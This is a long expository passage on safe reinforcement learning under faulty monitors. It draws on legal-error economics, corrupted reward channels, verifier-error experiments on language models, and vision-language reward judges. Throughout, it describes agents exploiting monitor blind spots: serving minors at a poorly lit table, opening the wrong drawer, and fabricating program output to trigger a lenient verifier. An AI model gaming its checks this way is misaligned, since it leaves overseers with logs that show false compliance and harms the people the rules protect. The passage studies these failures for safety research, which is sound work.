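With a penalty weight of 5, the agents avoided combat, which gained them nothing and incurred the highest possible cost, averaged over three runs per setting. The software rescales reward and cost before weighing them, so a weight of 5 here doesn't correspond to *k* = 5 for the robot. The monitor raised no false alarms in these battles, so the weight alone was enough to produce avoidance. If there were false alarms, a rule that sets the weight automatically would tend to raise it.

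Shmueli and Shperberg also construct a case in which no penalty weight, however large, corrects the agent's behavior. An agent chooses once between a safe action, which earns 0, and an unsafe one, which earns 1 and has a true cost of 1. The agent learns from a model that predicts costs. The model's training data never included the unsafe event, so it predicts a cost of 0 for both actions, and the agent picks the unsafe one. The software measures the true cost and keeps raising the penalty weight without limit, but the penalty is that weight multiplied by the predicted cost, so it stays at 0. In the robot's case this corresponds to *m* = 1. If a model instead underestimates every cost by the same proportion, a higher weight makes up for the error.

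An agent can avoid its task even without a penalty. In *Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints*, Roldan Sanchez, de las Heras Molins and colleagues (2026) tested planners that had to reach a goal along a lane crossed by a forbidden area. Standing still broke no rule. A method that put the constraints first satisfied both in every run but never reached the goal. When the researchers gave progress priority, their own method reached the goal every time but broke the lower-ranked constraint. These planners had exact information, unlike learning agents with a faulty monitor, but the results suggest why the wording of a rule matters. The original bolt also required the robot to bring every guest a drink, so a robot that served no one would break that rule and no longer get 0 for refraining.

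Theoretical work on noisy costs often assumes a different kind of error from misclassification. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (2021), for instance, models the cost an agent observes as the true cost plus a noise term. If that noise averages zero, the agent's estimate approaches the true cost as it gathers more data. When a monitor misclassifies events, the cost it reports averages *f* plus *J* times the true cost, and the agent's estimate approaches that value instead.

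Some recent methods more closely resemble the monitor's situation. *TraCeS* (2025) learns a constraint from labels that accept or reject an agent's behavior, and its policies stayed within the constraint even when some labels were wrong. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) measures how often a learned classifier mistakes unsafe actions for safe ones and safe actions for unsafe ones. It finds that the first error occurs at a non-negligible rate, and treats the second as a sign of conservatism.

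### The economics of legal error

Economists have studied the same problem in courts, which sometimes acquit guilty people and convict innocent ones. Ivan Png analyzed it in 1986, followed by Polinsky and Shavell (1989) in *Legal Error, Litigation, and the Incentive to Obey the Law*. Their later survey, *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (2005), gives the standard derivation. Its example is a police force that stops drivers at random and tests their blood for alcohol. The test can read too low, which leads to a mistaken acquittal (a missed violation), or too high, which leads to a mistaken conviction (a false alarm).

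Let *p* be the chance that the police stop a driver, *k* the fine and *b* what the driver gains by breaking the law. A driver who breaks the law expects to pay *pk*(1 − *m*), and one who obeys it expects to pay *pkf*. The driver therefore breaks the law if *b* is greater than the difference, *pkJ*. With *p* = 1, this is the robot's condition for taking wine to the nearby minor. Both kinds of error lower *J* by the same amount, so they weaken the incentive to obey equally. Polinsky and Shavell credit Png with first stressing the less obvious part of this result, that punishing innocent people makes obeying the law less worthwhile.

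False alarms and missed violations weaken the incentive to obey equally only when the law-abiding option can also trigger a false alarm. A robot that serves an adult still runs that risk, just as a sober driver still risks a faulty test. But if the robot refuses a minor and serves no one, the monitor has nothing to judge, so the false-alarm rate *f* doesn't affect the choice and only missed violations weaken the incentive.

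According to Polinsky and Shavell, mistaken acquittals also draw people into an activity, while mistaken convictions keep them out of it. They report Png's remedy of a higher fine, which can restore deterrence but discourages participation, and a subsidy for taking part, which can offset that discouragement.

Wang and colleagues' surrogate reward already combines a higher penalty with a subsidy. When it is multiplied by *K*, the intended penalty for a violation, the agent receives a penalty of *K* / *J* per flag and a subsidy of *fK* / *J* for every delivery the monitor judges. The legal subsidy and the correction for noisy rewards are therefore the same mechanism.

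The equal weight of the two errors may describe machines better than people. *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence* (Rizzolli and Stanca, 2012) shows in theory that wrongful convictions weaken deterrence more than wrongful acquittals when people dislike risk or losses. A standard reinforcement learner has neither aversion because it maximizes its average reward.

Errors can also make an agent too careful. Polinsky and Shavell consider people who choose how much precaution to take when a court will observe it imprecisely. Under fairly general conditions, these people take more precaution than the law requires, because a little extra greatly reduces the risk of a mistaken conviction. A robot with a speed limit near guests would have the same reason to drive below the limit if the monitor measured its speed with error. The three-policy map doesn't include this effect, because in it the robot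 can only serve or refrain, and *f* is fixed.

### Punishing the wrong party

Lando (2006), in *Does Wrongful Conviction Lower Deterrence?*, objects that the standard result covers only mistakes about the act, such as a speed camera misjudging how fast a car was going. A camera can also make a mistake about identity, by misreading a license plate and fining the wrong driver. Drivers run the same risk of receiving someone else's fine whether or not they speed, so that risk doesn't affect the decision, and the expected extra fine for speeding remains *k*(1 − *m*).

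Garoupa and Rizzolli (2012), in *Wrongful Convictions Do Lower Deterrence*, reply that whenever a court convicts the wrong person, the guilty one goes free. In their example, a criminal faces a 0.5 probability of a $50 fine, so a crime must bring more than $25 to be worthwhile. Mistakes about identity add a 10% risk of a wrongful fine for everyone. As Lando argues, that risk doesn't affect the decision to commit a crime, because people face it either way. But the misdirected convictions also lower a criminal's own chance of conviction, say to 0.4, and the threshold falls to $20. Lando had considered this effect and estimated it at about three percentage points of the expected sanction, even on generous assumptions. Mungan (2017), in *Wrongful Convictions, Deterrence, and Stigma Dilution*, found no consensus among economists on the question.

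Whether Lando's argument applies to a monitor depends on whose identity the monitor confuses. The argument fails if the monitor confuses two guests. A false match then causes a false alarm, but the robot can avoid the alarm by not serving. In Lando's terms, this is therefore a mistake about the act, even though it arises from confusing two people.

Lando's case does arise if the monitor confuses the servers. Suppose two robots work at the party and the monitor notices every violation but blames the wrong robot with probability *x*. Each violation by the second robot adds an expected penalty of *kx* to the first, whatever the first one does, so this penalty doesn't affect the first robot's choice, as Lando says. But the expected penalty for the first robot's own violations falls to *k*(1 − *x*), as Garoupa and Rizzolli would predict. At *g* = 1 and *k* = 1.25, serving minors brings a net gain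 once *x* exceeds 0.2, even though the monitor notices every violation. If the monitor instead penalized both robots whenever it was unsure, each would receive the full penalty for its own violations and Lando's conclusion would hold. Even then, a robot that could escape blame by staying in the kitchen would have a reason to stay there.

Lando also describes an indirect effect that could be larger at a party than in a city. Criminals who pass up a crime may worry that someone else will commit it and that the police will blame them. Lando puts this risk at 0.005 in an example with ten other suspects, and considers it negligible. At the party there might be only one robot and one human waiter. If the waiter serves half of the minors the robot refuses, and the monitor mistakes one server for the other a fifth of the time, the risk of wrongly penalizing the robot is 0.1 per refusal. The robot's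 expected penalty is then 0.1*k* for refusing a minor and 0.8*k* for serving one. This raises the smallest penalty that keeps the robot from serving minors from 1.25 to about 1.43 times the task reward.

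## What does an agent learn from errors that follow a pattern?

An agent's behavior cannot change *m* and *f* when the monitor errs at random, but it partly determines them when the errors follow a pattern. Suppose the party monitor misses every violation at one poorly lit table and catches every violation elsewhere. If a fifth of the minors' drinks go to that table, *m* is 0.2. If the robot learns to serve minors only there, *m* rises to 1, although the monitor works as before.

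### A corrupted reward channel

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives this problem a general form by adding a *corruption function* to the Markov decision process. The function takes the agent's state and the true reward there, and returns the reward the agent observes. The two rewards may be equal in most states. In one of the paper's examples, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. It observes the maximum reward there, so it has an incentive to stay. In another, real example, an agent in a boat-racing game circled in a lagoon, hitting the same targets for points, and lost every race.

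"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" measures an agent's performance by its *regret*, the true reward it forgoes compared with the best policy for the world it is in. The paper proves that if the observed reward can be corrupted in any way, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent. So no agent can be sure to do well without some assumption about the corruption.

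The proof pairs each world with a mirror world. Rewards run from 0 to 1, and a state with a true reward of 0.9 in one world has a true reward of 0.1 in the other. The corruption function makes the observed rewards the same in both worlds, so the agent acts the same way in both. Its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 per step, so an agent that earns 90 over 100 steps in one world earns 10 in the other.

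The party robot can face the same ambiguity. If it serves beer to a guest at the dim table and receives no penalty, the guest is either an adult or a minor whom the monitor can't see properly. Both cases give the robot the same experience, however often it repeats the delivery.

The positive results for random errors are consistent with this theorem because they assume a positive *J*. This rules out the mirror world, since a perfect monitor's mirror image has a *J* of −1. The results also assume that *m* and *f* are the same at every table. If these rates differ between tables, a positive average *J* gives no protection at a table where *J* is 0.

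Everitt and colleagues prove that even a few corrupt states among many sound ones can badly mislead an agent. They construct cases in which at most two of 100 doubtful states are corrupt and most states offer a good reward. An ordinary learner can still lose 0.99 of a possible 1 per step, because it searches for the highest observed reward and may find it in a corrupt state. An agent that treats observed rewards only as evidence about the true ones can do just as badly, since it can't tell which states are corrupt.

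Evidence from elsewhere does help. An ordinary learner observes a state's reward only while it is in that state, so nothing ever contradicts the reward it observes in the shower. If the robot could also ask a person in the kitchen about showering, it could find the error. One vantage point known to be reliable is enough, as is a majority vote among more than twice as many vantage points as could be corrupt. The other approach is to optimize less thoroughly. A *quantilising* agent picks at random among all states whose observed reward exceeds a threshold. Its average loss is at most about 0.06 per step if at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, good states are plentiful, and the agent can stay in any state it chooses.

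### Delay, plateau and collapse

These theorems concern worst cases. To study ordinary training, Egashira and colleagues introduced patterned errors into a verifier and used it to train language models. The models had to solve sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B each trained for up to 500 steps, with 256 answers per step and four per problem. A correct verifier recorded the true score, but the models never received its results.

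Two of the planted patterns were false alarms. Under one, the verifier rejected correct answers that used a certain mathematical notation, and under the other, it rejected correct answers in English. The remaining two were missed violations. Under one, the verifier accepted wrong answers that were close enough to the correct one, and under the other, it accepted any answer that contained a particular word.

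| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B, sums solved | OLMo3-7B, sums solved | Course of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% | |
| none | 85.6% | 93.5% | ideal |
| rejects a common notation | 85.2% | 93.0% | delay |
| accepts answers within 10% | 69.2% | 54.3% | plateau |
| accepts "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | plateau |
| accepts "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | collapse |

The false alarms only delayed learning, because the models could learn to avoid them. The verifier that rejected English turned down almost all of Qwen's right answers at first, but Qwen switched to Chinese and then learned to add. But if a verifier rejects all answers to one kind of problem, the model has no alternative to switch to and learns nothing from those problems.

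Missed violations did more damage. A verifier that accepted near misses was accepting almost every wrong answer by about step 50. All four answers to a problem then earned the same reward, so the model had nothing to learn from. Its accuracy stopped improving but didn't fall, since rewarding answers close to the right one still pushes the model toward it.

The two trigger words led to very different results, although the verifier treated them identically. When the trigger was "Certainly", the models opened their answers with the word and mostly went on to reason correctly. When it was "python", they wrote what looked like a program and then made up its output. These models tended to write code when they used the word "python", and training reinforced that habit along with the word.

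### Which patterns take hold

Egashira and colleagues propose two quantities that determine the outcome. One is how often the trigger appears in the model's answers before training. The other, the *conditional advantage*, measures whether answers containing the trigger are better or worse than the model's other answers to the same problem, according to the correct verifier. They tested this by training OLMo3-7B 51 times, each time with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Four of the phrases illustrate the result:

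| Trigger | Answers containing it before training | Conditional advantage | Final true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

A phrase that tends to appear in good answers becomes more common as those answers do, and the model then earns full reward whether or not its sums are right. If a phrase tends to appear in bad answers and is common at the start, it can ruin the model. With "reason step by", the model ended up repeating the instructions instead of answering. If such a phrase is rare, the model tends to drop it before the error has much effect.

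Gupta and Joshi summarize this as the conditional advantage multiplied by the initial frequency. This product predicts damage better than the overall error rate does, but the four phrases suggest that a single number loses information. The product is about −0.017 for the phrase that destroyed the model, −0.008 for the harmless one, and positive for the two that held the model back. The sign indicates what kind of damage to expect, and the frequency indicates whether a harmful phrase will take hold.

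A verifier that makes fewer errors overall can even lead to worse models. When the researchers halved the range of accepted near misses, so that the verifier accepted them only above the right answer or only below it, it made strictly fewer errors on any given set of answers. The models still did worse, especially OLMo, probably because a one-sided range pushes the model steadily toward overestimating or underestimating.

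An error also has to be consistent. When the verifier accepted answers with "python" only 80% of the time, learning was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the models didn't pick up the trigger at all. The agent must also encounter the error. A version of Qwen that had already learned to follow instructions never wrote "python" during training, so the planted error had no effect on it. But the same model collapsed under most of the near-miss verifiers, which the original Qwen had survived. The damage therefore depends on the agent's existing habits as well as on the verifier.

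The main results held across three random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter model. Still, the researchers planted these errors themselves, in a task with a single right answer. Gupta and Joshi report similar outcomes for errors that nobody planted. In one case, a language model judged mathematics answers, and five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted.

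### Rewards from camera images

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early example of the same perception problem in robotics. People watched pairs of short video clips and chose the better one, and software learned a reward from their choices. A robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp from the camera's position. The developers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the judges estimate depth. Although these judges were people rather than classifiers, their errors also followed a pattern, because they depended on where the hand was relative to the camera.

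Researchers have since handed much of this judging to *vision-language models*, which can estimate from images and text whether a video shows a robot carrying out an instruction. In an early study, *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) rewarded agents in three game worlds according to how closely their behavior matched a written instruction. These agents often did worse than agents rewarded only for exploring. The reward models gave high scores even when the researchers played a clip backwards or inserted "do not" into the instruction. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agents drifted toward the easiest actions that earned a reward, such as moving in a certain direction.

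As in the arithmetic experiments, accepting failures did more harm than rejecting successes. *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (2019) found the same for robots that learn from images, though with random errors. Yet vision-language models tend to accept failures when asked directly whether an attempt succeeded. *VLAW* (2026) reports that a model asked for a plain yes or no judged too many attempts successful, and that counting an attempt as a success only above 80% confidence made wrongly accepted attempts much rarer in a sample of 40.

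Newer models are better, but how much better depends on the scene. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) had 22 vision-language models score 2,831 robot recordings from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect). GPT-5's scores were off by an average of 0.28 points on one collection of recordings and 1.37 on another. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model built for robotics, gave a 5 to an attempt that left a drawer closed and a 2 to one that opened it.

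Such errors carried over into training. Lee and colleagues trained a real robot arm to open a drawer and to place a toy monkey on a towel, and tested each result 20 times. When a person gave the rewards, the arm succeeded in 90% of the drawer trials and 75% of the toy trials. The rates were 80% and 50% with their own reward model, and 45% and 10% with the Gemini model.

Chen (2026), in *RoboJev*, tested more recent models on a simpler question, whether an attempt succeeded or failed. The measure was *balanced accuracy*, the average of the shares of successes and of failures judged correctly. Doubling it and subtracting 1 gives *J*:

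| Judge | *J* on one common robot arm | *J* in eight other settings |
|---|---|---|
| RoboJev-27B | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.84 | 0.48 |

RoboJev had trained on recordings of the first robot and received more images per attempt than the other two, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. But all three judges lost a third or more of their *J* in the other settings. The causes Chen names include the object being out of sight, the video ending too early, and something spilling between two sampled frames. *Rewarding DINO* (2026) also notes that rewards predicted from images become less accurate when something blocks the view. An agent that can move, or move objects, can influence all of these conditions. Chen did not use RoboJev to train a robot, and cautions that neither a low average error nor high confidence makes such a detector a safety monitor.

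### The wrong drawer

In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. The reward came from Robometer, a model that estimates from eight video frames whether the robot has done what it was told. Before training, the arm opened the middle drawer in 17.2% of attempts. In another 14.1%, it pulled the upper drawer further open instead.

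| Source of the reward | Right drawer, change in points | Wrong drawer, change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| the simulator's own record | +13.9 | +1.6 |

After training with either visual model, the arm was better at the task but also opened the wrong drawer more often. After training with the simulator's error-free record, only the successes clearly increased. The trained policies showed the same pattern on a physical robot, where the wrong-drawer rate was 8.3% before training, 24.2% after training with Robometer and 10.0% after training with the simulator's record.

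The usual checks would have missed this. In the simulation, Robometer scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. But most of the failures achieved little and were easy to recognize. The figure was only 54%, barely better than chance, when the failures were all wrong-drawer attempts.

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a known formula for training under a KL penalty, the penalty for drifting from the initial policy:

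new share of an outcome ∝ old share × exp(score / *β*)

Here *β* is the strength of the KL penalty. Suppose that 17% of attempts open the right drawer, 14% open the wrong one and 69% achieve nothing. If both kinds of opened drawer receive the same high score, and training doubles their weight relative to the rest, the shares become 26%, 21% and 53%. Wrong-drawer attempts become more common without scoring higher than successes, because an outcome only has to score higher than the ones it replaces to spread. The formula also fits the model that never wrote "python", since an outcome with an initial share of zero stays at zero.

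This rule needs only the untrained policy's attempts and their scores, so the researchers could use it to predict the result before training. In a second task, the arm had to stack a red cube on a block while a decoy cube lay nearby. They calculated that training would reinforce stacking the decoy in only one of three arrangements. Wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% of attempts in that arrangement and disappeared in the other two.

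Lee and colleagues seem to have reached the opposite conclusion about average accuracy. In simulation, they found a strong correlation (0.83) between a reward model's accuracy on held-out recordings and the success of the robot trained with it. Both findings can be true, because Lee and colleagues counted successes, and successes also rose in the drawer experiment. Average accuracy can predict how well a robot learns its task without predicting what else it learns, which in the drawer experiment was visible only in a separate count of wrong drawers.

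### Favorable tables, hours and guests

The same reasoning should apply to a monitor of people, although extending it from drawers to guests is an inference. The party monitor described earlier misses 20 violations and raises 90 false alarms. If those errors are random, a robot that earns 1 per delivery and loses 5 per flag serves adults and refuses minors.

Now suppose that all 20 missed violations occur at the dim table, and all 90 false alarms at a table by the window, where glare makes adults look younger to the monitor. The guests keep fixed seats, so the robot can learn at which seats serving alcohol brings a penalty:

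| Servings | Monitor's verdict | Gain per serving | What the robot learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 to minors at the dim table | never flags | +1 | serve |
| 80 to minors elsewhere | always flags | −4 | refuse |
| 90 to adults by the window | always flags | −4 | refuse |
| 810 to adults elsewhere | never flags | +1 | serve |

The trained robot delivers 830 drinks and the monitor raises no flags. The monitor's log suggests perfect compliance, but 20 minors have received alcohol and 90 adults have gone without. *J* was 0.70 before training. On the trained robot's servings it is 0, because the monitor misses every violation that still occurs.

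A larger penalty doesn't help if the monitor misses every violation at the dim table, but it can help if the monitor catches some. With a penalty of 5, the robot gains from serving a minor only at tables where the monitor misses more than 80% of violations. It doesn't gain at a table where the monitor misses half, much as a trigger that worked half the time didn't influence the language models. At a table where the monitor misses 90%, the penalty would have to exceed 10, and every false alarm elsewhere would then carry that larger penalty too.

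The robot may also shift more of its work to the dim table. If it has time for only a limited number of deliveries, each one to a table leaves fewer for the others, a trade-off like the one between outcomes in the drawer experiment. Suppose false alarms elsewhere are random, at a rate of 0.1. An adult's drink then earns an average of 0.5 at an ordinary table, while any drink earns 1 at the dim one. The robot earns more by spending its evening at the dim table, and the minors there receive more alcohol than they did before training.

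To learn this behavior, the robot only needs to find that deliveries at one table bring more reward than deliveries at another, which is what reinforcement learning is designed to find. It doesn't need to deceive anyone or know that a monitor exists. It also doesn't need to sense anyone's age. Away from the dim table, it refuses minors only because serving at their seats brings penalties, and at the dim table it earns the same reward for serving a minor as for serving an adult.

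The favorable circumstance could also be a time of day or a kind of person. If the monitor misses more violations after sunset and the robot can sense the light, the robot can learn to be stricter in the afternoon than in the evening. If the monitor tends to mistake tall teenagers for adults, a robot that can sense height learns that serving tall guests is rarely penalized. Real classifiers of age and identity err more often on some groups than on others, so the same could happen with traits other than height.

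Whether a robot learns such a pattern depends on its sensors and its circumstances. If the lighting and the seating changed unpredictably every evening, and its sensors registered neither, the monitor's errors would look random to it even though they followed a pattern. The robot's freedom to choose also matters. Gupta and Joshi distinguish errors that a model can trigger from errors tied to particular problems, which it can't choose. They report that errors of the second kind either gradually reduce accuracy or do limited damage. A robot that had to answer every call in order couldn't seek out the dim table, but it would still learn that it could safely serve anyone who called from there.

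## How does one wrong label affect a rule about a sequence of events?

The errors described so far each affect a single verdict. If the monitor overlooks one serving of beer to a minor, it can still judge the next serving correctly. A rule such as "exactly one drink each" is more fragile, because the monitor judges each serving by its record of earlier ones. A wrong label makes that record wrong, so the monitor can misjudge later servings even if it labels them correctly.

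### An error in the record

The part of the bolt's automaton that counts one guest's drinks needs only three states: no drink yet, one drink, and rule broken. Each label "this guest received a drink" moves it one state forward, and it can't leave the last state. The table follows one guest under a correct record and under two records with a single wrong label each:

| Event | Correct record | Monitor misses the guest's first drink | Monitor credits the guest with a neighbor's drink |
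|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbor gets a drink | no drink yet | no drink yet | one drink |
| Guest gets a first drink | one drink | no drink yet | rule broken |
| Guest gets a second drink | rule broken | one drink | rule broken |

In the third column, the monitor misses a violation by letting the second drink pass. In the fourth, it raises a false alarm by penalizing the first drink. In both cases, the monitor labelled the serving itself correctly but reached the wrong verdict because of an earlier mistake.

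A false alarm can also remove the robot's incentive to follow the rest of the rule. The original bolt's automaton for two guests has a single broken state, and the bolt gives its reward only for satisfying the whole rule. Once a wrong label has moved the automaton to that state, the robot can no longer earn the reward, so it loses nothing by serving beer to the minor. It can then learn a separate policy for the broken state and deliver anything to anyone.

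Such errors accumulate. If each event has a 2% chance of a wrong label and nothing corrects the record, the probability that the record is still correct after *n* events is 0.98ⁿ, which is 82% after 10 events and 36% after 50. For a 95% chance of a correct record after 50 events, the error rate would have to be about 0.1%. Keeping a separate automaton for each guest confines each error to one guest's record. If 25 guests account for two events each, any one guest's record has a 96% chance of being correct, and on average one guest's record is wrong.

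Some rules withstand some kinds of error. Ferguson, Logan and Standefer (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification*, distinguish four things that can happen to a sequence of events on its way to a monitor: an event changes into another, disappears, appears twice, or swaps places with its neighbor. Messages from the Mars Science Laboratory, for example, sometimes arrive out of order. A rule is immune to a disturbance if the disturbance never changes the verdict. For three possible party rules, the answers are:

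| Can it change the verdict? | Wrong event | Lost event | Repeated event | Swapped events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alcohol to minors | yes | yes | no | no |
| Exactly one drink each | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Drink before snack | yes | yes | no | yes |

A wrong event can affect any of these rules. The counting rule has an additional weakness, because it counts one drink as two if a camera registers the handover twice.

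### When the monitor confuses two guests

To count drinks per guest, the monitor must also assign each drink to the right person. Suppose Ana has had her drink and Bea hasn't, but the monitor mistakes Bea for Ana (a false match). Serving Bea then moves Ana's automaton to the broken state, and the robot loses *k*. If a delivery earns 1 and *k* is 5, the robot gets −4 for serving Bea and 0 for skipping her. If the monitor confuses the two women every time and they keep their seats, the robot learns to serve whichever of them it reaches first and skip the other. If the confusion were random, the robot would skip Bea only if it occurred in more than a fifth of encounters, the same limit as for other false alarms at this penalty.

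If the monitor builds its guest list from the faces it sees, Ana and Bea share one entry, and the log shows no error because everyone on the list got a drink. If the host supplies a list with both names, the robot can't satisfy the rule, because the monitor records Bea's drink as a second one for Ana and leaves Bea's entry empty.

In a false non-match, a guest who has had his drink comes back without his jacket, and the monitor does not recognize him and opens a new record in the state "no drink yet". The robot can then serve him a second drink and collect the full reward. The original rule even encourages this, because it requires the robot to bring every guest a drink and the new record shows a guest who hasn't had one. As with serving minors, a penalty of 5 deters the robot unless the monitor misses more than 80% of such cases.

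An identity error can also affect the rule about minors. If the monitor estimates each guest's age once and stores it with the face, and then mistakes a sixteen-year-old girl for her adult sister, it can give the girl an adult's record. It then allows every beer she receives.

Even a low false-match rate can make at least one confusion likely, because the monitor can confuse any guest with any other. Thirty guests form 30 × 29 / 2 = 435 pairs. If the false-match rate is 1 in 1,000 per pair, the chance of at least one confusion is 1 − 0.999⁴³⁵, or about 35%. With sixty guests there are 1,770 pairs, and the chance rises to 83%. Keeping the chance at 1% for thirty guests would require a false-match rate of about 1 in 43,000 per pair. This calculation is optimistic for a family party because it treats all pairs as equally easy to tell apart, and relatives often look alike.

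### Reward machines with unreliable labels

Most research on damaged records concerns *reward machines*, which are automata like the bolt's that issue a reward at each step. The machine's state serves as the agent's memory, as the bolt's state serves as the party robot's.

In *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (2022), Li, Chen and colleagues had agents estimate the machine's state from uncertain labels. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (2024) extended this work. The agents received the true rewards during training, so label errors could affect only their estimate of the state. Label errors do more damage to the party robot, because the bolt computes both its state and its rewards from the same faulty labels.

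The two papers compare three main ways of estimating the state:

- *Thresholding* treats every label with a probability of at least 0.5 as true and advances the automaton as if there were no doubt.
- *Independent belief updating* keeps a probability for each state of the automaton. At every step, it adds up the probabilities of all the ways to arrive in a state, treating each new label as independent of the earlier ones. Robot planners often work with probabilities over possible states, as *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) explains in a review of the field.
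- *State modelling* trains a neural network with memory to predict the automaton's state directly from everything the agent has observed.

The differences appeared in three small simulated worlds. In the first, a mining robot must dig up gold and take it to a depot, but it can't reliably tell gold from worthless iron pyrite. In the second, a vehicle with only a forward-facing camera must cross an intersection to fetch a package and return, and it receives a delayed penalty for running a red light. In the third, a cleaning robot must make sure that three kitchen chores are done before it leaves the house. Each chore has a one-in-three chance of being done already, but the robot can't see which ones are done until it enters the kitchen.

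| World | Thresholding | Independent belief updating | State modelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining | digs up pyrite and heads for the depot | digs repeatedly in the same place | digs in several places |
| Traffic light | reverses through red lights | waits for green | waits for green |
| Kitchen | does the chores | wanders around outside | does the chores |

Under thresholding, the mining robot went to a nearby square that its model gave a 60% chance of containing gold. The model was wrong, but thresholding treated the 60% as certainty. At the intersection, the camera can't see the light when the vehicle reverses. Because the light is red less than half the time, thresholding then always recorded no violation. Reversing also got the vehicle through faster. Like the party robot at the dim table, the vehicle learned to act where its violations would go unrecorded, in this case by the vehicle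 itself.

In the traffic and kitchen worlds, state modelling did about as well as an agent that knew the automaton's true state, averaged over eight runs. An agent with a memory but no reward machine made little progress. All three methods succeeded in a fourth world, where a robot car had to touch a pillar of a named color. The labels were least certain at the edge of the pillar's range, and the car could drive closer to make them more certain. An agent can therefore also learn to reduce label errors if the true reward makes that worthwhile.

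These agents learned with uncertain labels from the start. *Assessing the Robustness of Intelligence-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2023) instead trained agents with perfect labels and then altered the labels at a set rate. Li and colleagues take its finding as evidence that existing reward-machine algorithms are brittle.

### Why ten frames are not ten votes

The robot that kept digging in one place was following its estimate of the automaton's state. If a square has a 0.3 chance of containing gold, independent belief updating puts the chance of having found gold at 0.3 after one dig, 0.51 after two and 1 − 0.7ᵏ after *k*. But either every dig there yields gold or none does, so the chance stays at 0.3. The cleaning robot's estimate went wrong in the same way. After ten steps outside the kitchen, the method gave each chore a 98% chance of having been done, although the robot had seen nothing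 new. The robot therefore had no reason to go in.

A wrong label does more harm when the automaton has a state it can't leave. Li and colleagues construct a case in which an agent first gives a 50% chance that an event has occurred, then sees proof that it hasn't. The correct estimate is now zero, but independent belief updating can't return to zero because the automaton has no transition out of the state "event has occurred". Similarly, a monitor that gave a 50% chance that a guest had taken a drink couldn't lower that estimate to zero, even if it later got a clear view of the person who really took it.

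This mistake is easy to make with cameras because they supply so many frames. With the party monitor's original counts, a guest it labels as a minor in one frame is a minor 47% of the time. If the monitor treats further frames as independent evidence, its estimate rises to 88% after a second such label and 98% after a third. But a woman of twenty who looks sixteen in one frame will probably look sixteen in the next. If the error comes entirely from her face, the extra frames add no information, and the estimate should stay at 47%.

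Majority voting has the same weakness. A monitor that misjudges minors in 20% of frames, independently each time, would get six or more of ten frames wrong for only 0.6% of them. If the same 20% of minors look adult in every frame, the vote is wrong for 20%. Most real cases lie somewhere between. A standard formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent votes that *n* correlated ones are worth:

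effective votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *ρ* is the correlation between the errors in any two frames. At *ρ* = 0.5, ten frames count as 1.8 independent votes, and no number of frames counts as more than 2. Changing the angle or lighting helps only to the extent that it lowers *ρ*.

Persistent errors also affect fewer people. Suppose each guest has a 2% chance of being someone the monitor always misreads, and the monitor reads everyone else correctly. With 25 guests and two events each, the whole record is right 60% of the time, compared with 36% for independent errors. But the monitor misreads the affected guests at every event, however long the party lasts.

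For the mining robot, the remedy was to count each square only once. This works on a grid, where it is obvious when two digs are in the same place, but it is harder to apply to faces and camera angles, which vary continuously. State modelling can learn which errors occur together, but it needs correct labels for training. Li and colleagues trained the estimators on 2,000 correctly labelled episodes for each of the three larger worlds. A simulator supplies these labels automatically, but at a real party someone would have to record who drank what.

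### Learning the automaton from noisy records

Parać, Nodari and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels*, dropped the requirement for correct labels. Their agent also has to learn the automaton from its own noisy records. It converts each sensor reading into a probability that the event occurred, then uses these probabilities to sample several versions of what may have happened in each episode. A logic program then searches for the automaton that best balances simplicity against explaining the most likely versions. The agent trains on this automaton with independent belief updating, and searches for a new one when the predicted outcomes of episodes differ too much from the actual ones.

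That last step assumes that the agent always knows when an episode has ended and whether it succeeded. The paper's tasks are errands in a simulated office, where success is easy to define. At the party, success depends on whether the robot kept the rule, which is what the monitor is meant to determine.

In 2026, Parac and colleagues extended the method to neural-network policies and to a second world, in which a drifting ball must touch other balls in a given order of colors. They set the sensors' confidence at 100%, 90% or 80%, where 80% means that a reported event is real four times out of five. In the main experiments, usually only the sensor for the first required event was noisy. The method solved all six tasks and usually performed nearly as well as agents that received the correct automaton, although its performance dropped on one office task at 80%. A method that assumed the labels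 were correct performed much worse when they were noisy.

Coffee machines are so rare in the simulated office that a sensor reaches a confidence of 80% only if its error rates, *m* and *f*, are both about 0.5%. The party monitor's error rates are 20 to 40 times as high.

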